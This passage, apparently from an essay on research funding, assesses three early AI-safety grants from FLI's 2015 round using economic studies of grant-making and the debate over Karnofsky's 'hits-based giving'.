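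Three failures are still weak evidence. If a funder initially thinks grants of this kind are equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% success rate, three failures raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 68% (0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.34)). The funder should become a little more pessimistic, but has no reason to abandon this kind of research.

Even that change may be too large, because the calculation treats the three results as independent. Steunebrink's and Herd's projects both suffered when language models became the leading form of AI, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent failures. The three grants are also not a random sample, since their unusual subjects are what make them interesting. "Failure" is also a harsh word for Herd's project, since at least one later researcher has used its 2017 paper and criticised it in detail.

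The histories of the three projects are more informative than the number of failures. Herd's experiments could not start until somebody finished the model they depended on, and CFAR needed a measure of good reasoning before it could show that it had taught any. A funder could act on either lesson after a single project. Three projects are too few to estimate a success rate for unusual research, because one large success would have changed the apparent rate from zero to 33%.

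### What larger studies of funding have found

Economists have used far larger samples to compare ways of funding research. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied American life scientists under two systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chooses people, supports them for at least five years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, mostly funds defined projects for three to five years and is less forgiving at renewal.

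The economists compared 73 scientists whom the Hughes institute had appointed with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but mostly relied on government grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and measured how each group's work changed over time. The Hughes appointments increased the number of papers by about 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1% in their field. The Hughes scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work. One would expect both more hits and more flops if security had led people to take more risks.

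FLI's grants, which came a year at a time, were more like the government's system. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017 that true multi-year grants would have helped the winners plan their research and hire people. It called this a minor lesson, but the Hughes study suggests it may matter more for risky projects, because researchers who must report progress within a year have a reason to choose work that is sure to produce some.

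The study is a limited guide to funding AI safety. The Hughes institute gave its scientists more money as well as more freedom, so the economists could not fully separate the effects of the two. The institute also chose people who had already done excellent research. In 2015 few people had a long record in AI safety, and a funder who backed only proven researchers would have had to pass over Christiano, who had not finished his doctorate.

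*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), by Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt, also found that riskier projects were less likely to be renewed. It examined more than 100,000 National Institutes of Health grants between 1980 and 2015 and measured risk in four ways, including whether the scientists had moved away from their own earlier work and whether their results were extremely good or bad. The finding held for all four measures, and the penalty was larger for inexperienced scientists and new research areas. Steunebrink and Herd were working in a new area. If AI safety funders behaved the same way, these projects would have been hard to fund a second time even if the ideas were good.

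A single early grant can affect a researcher's funding for years. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed it. The two groups had nearly identical scores from reviewers, so luck largely decided who won. Over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much further funding, a difference of about €180,000, partly because the losers stopped applying. Russell's path from a grant to a research centre looks like an extreme case of this pattern, but Steunebrink and Herd, who also won grants in 2015, do not seem to have gained a similar advantage.

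Small grants can also work well when they pay for something specific. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied companies that had applied to the US Department of Energy for early-stage research grants of up to $150,000, comparing those ranked just above and just below the cutoff. Winning a grant raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. Howell concluded that the money helped by paying for prototypes, which let companies find out whether their technology worked. A simple working simulation could have tested Herd's theory of drift in the same way. But even a successful theory of machine motivation had no group of funders comparable to the investors waiting to buy shares in a successful energy company.

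### The argument for long shots

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the general case for risky grants in an April 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes can pay for many failures. A grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. He thought philanthropists were well placed to do this because they don't have to make a profit or satisfy voters.

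His examples included research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He argued that a funder who demanded strong evidence or expert agreement in advance would have missed such opportunities. Other funders will usually support good ideas that already have both.

This argument applies to a whole collection of grants. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of a large success, three grants have a 27% chance of producing at least one, while 37 have a 98% chance. FLI could therefore reasonably fund several projects that would each probably fail. The three projects cost only about 6% of the round, leaving the rest for projects more likely to succeed. But to justify its funding, a project with a 5% chance of success must be worth at least 20 times as much, if it works, as a project of the same cost that is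 certain to succeed.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. Under FLI's rule of multiplying a project's chance of success by its importance, a 1% chance of an outcome worth 1,000 points scores 10. If the real chance is 0.1%, the project should score only 1, but few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. A panel that funds the highest scores will also tend to choose the proposals it has overestimated the most.

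Funders are slow to learn of these mistakes from experience. If every grant had a 10% chance of success, a funder would still see 20 failures in a row about 12% of the time. A funder whose grants had only a 1% chance could go on for years explaining each failure as an expected part of looking for hits. Karnofsky's historical examples cannot show how often long shots succeed, because people chose them after they had succeeded and left out the long shots that failed, just as they would choose Christiano and Russell from the 2015 round.

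The approach can also make it harder to hold funders to account. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not always be able to justify its decisions fully in writing, and that it would not go to extreme lengths to avoid conflicts of interest. He often trusted his friends' judgement most, so excluding their ideas might mean missing some of the best grants. He proposed to disclose such ties and look for opposing views. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* criticised this kind of closeness in Open Philanthropy's later grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Fowler argued that people who face no consequences for terrible decisions have too little reason to avoid them, and suggested that independent reviewers might need to re-examine every major decision such people had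 taken part in.

Those ties also complicate the comparison between the 2015 projects. Christiano had good ideas, but he also knew the people funding the field, while Steunebrink worked in Switzerland and most of his collaborators were in Iceland. Someone close to the funders can find out what they value and explain a strange idea in person, so some of the difference in later support may have come from access to them.

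Coefficient Giving has since become more cautious. Its *Hits-Based Giving*, a newer page based on Karnofsky's essay, acknowledges that the organization's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer a safer grant. The page lists disappointments as well as successes, including malaria work that has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Staff now forecast each grant's chances and check the forecasts later, and the organization does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like.

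Herd's proposal would have met that last requirement easily, because his simulations would either have shown stable motivations or not. Salamon had a clear target for the number of students but none for how well they should reason afterwards. Steunebrink promised a "widely applicable" method without saying how anyone would recognise one. Forecasts would have helped with all three. FLI kept its reviewers' assessments confidential. If it had published their estimates for all 37 projects, people could now check whether the panel had been too hopeful about unusual ideas or about safety research in general.
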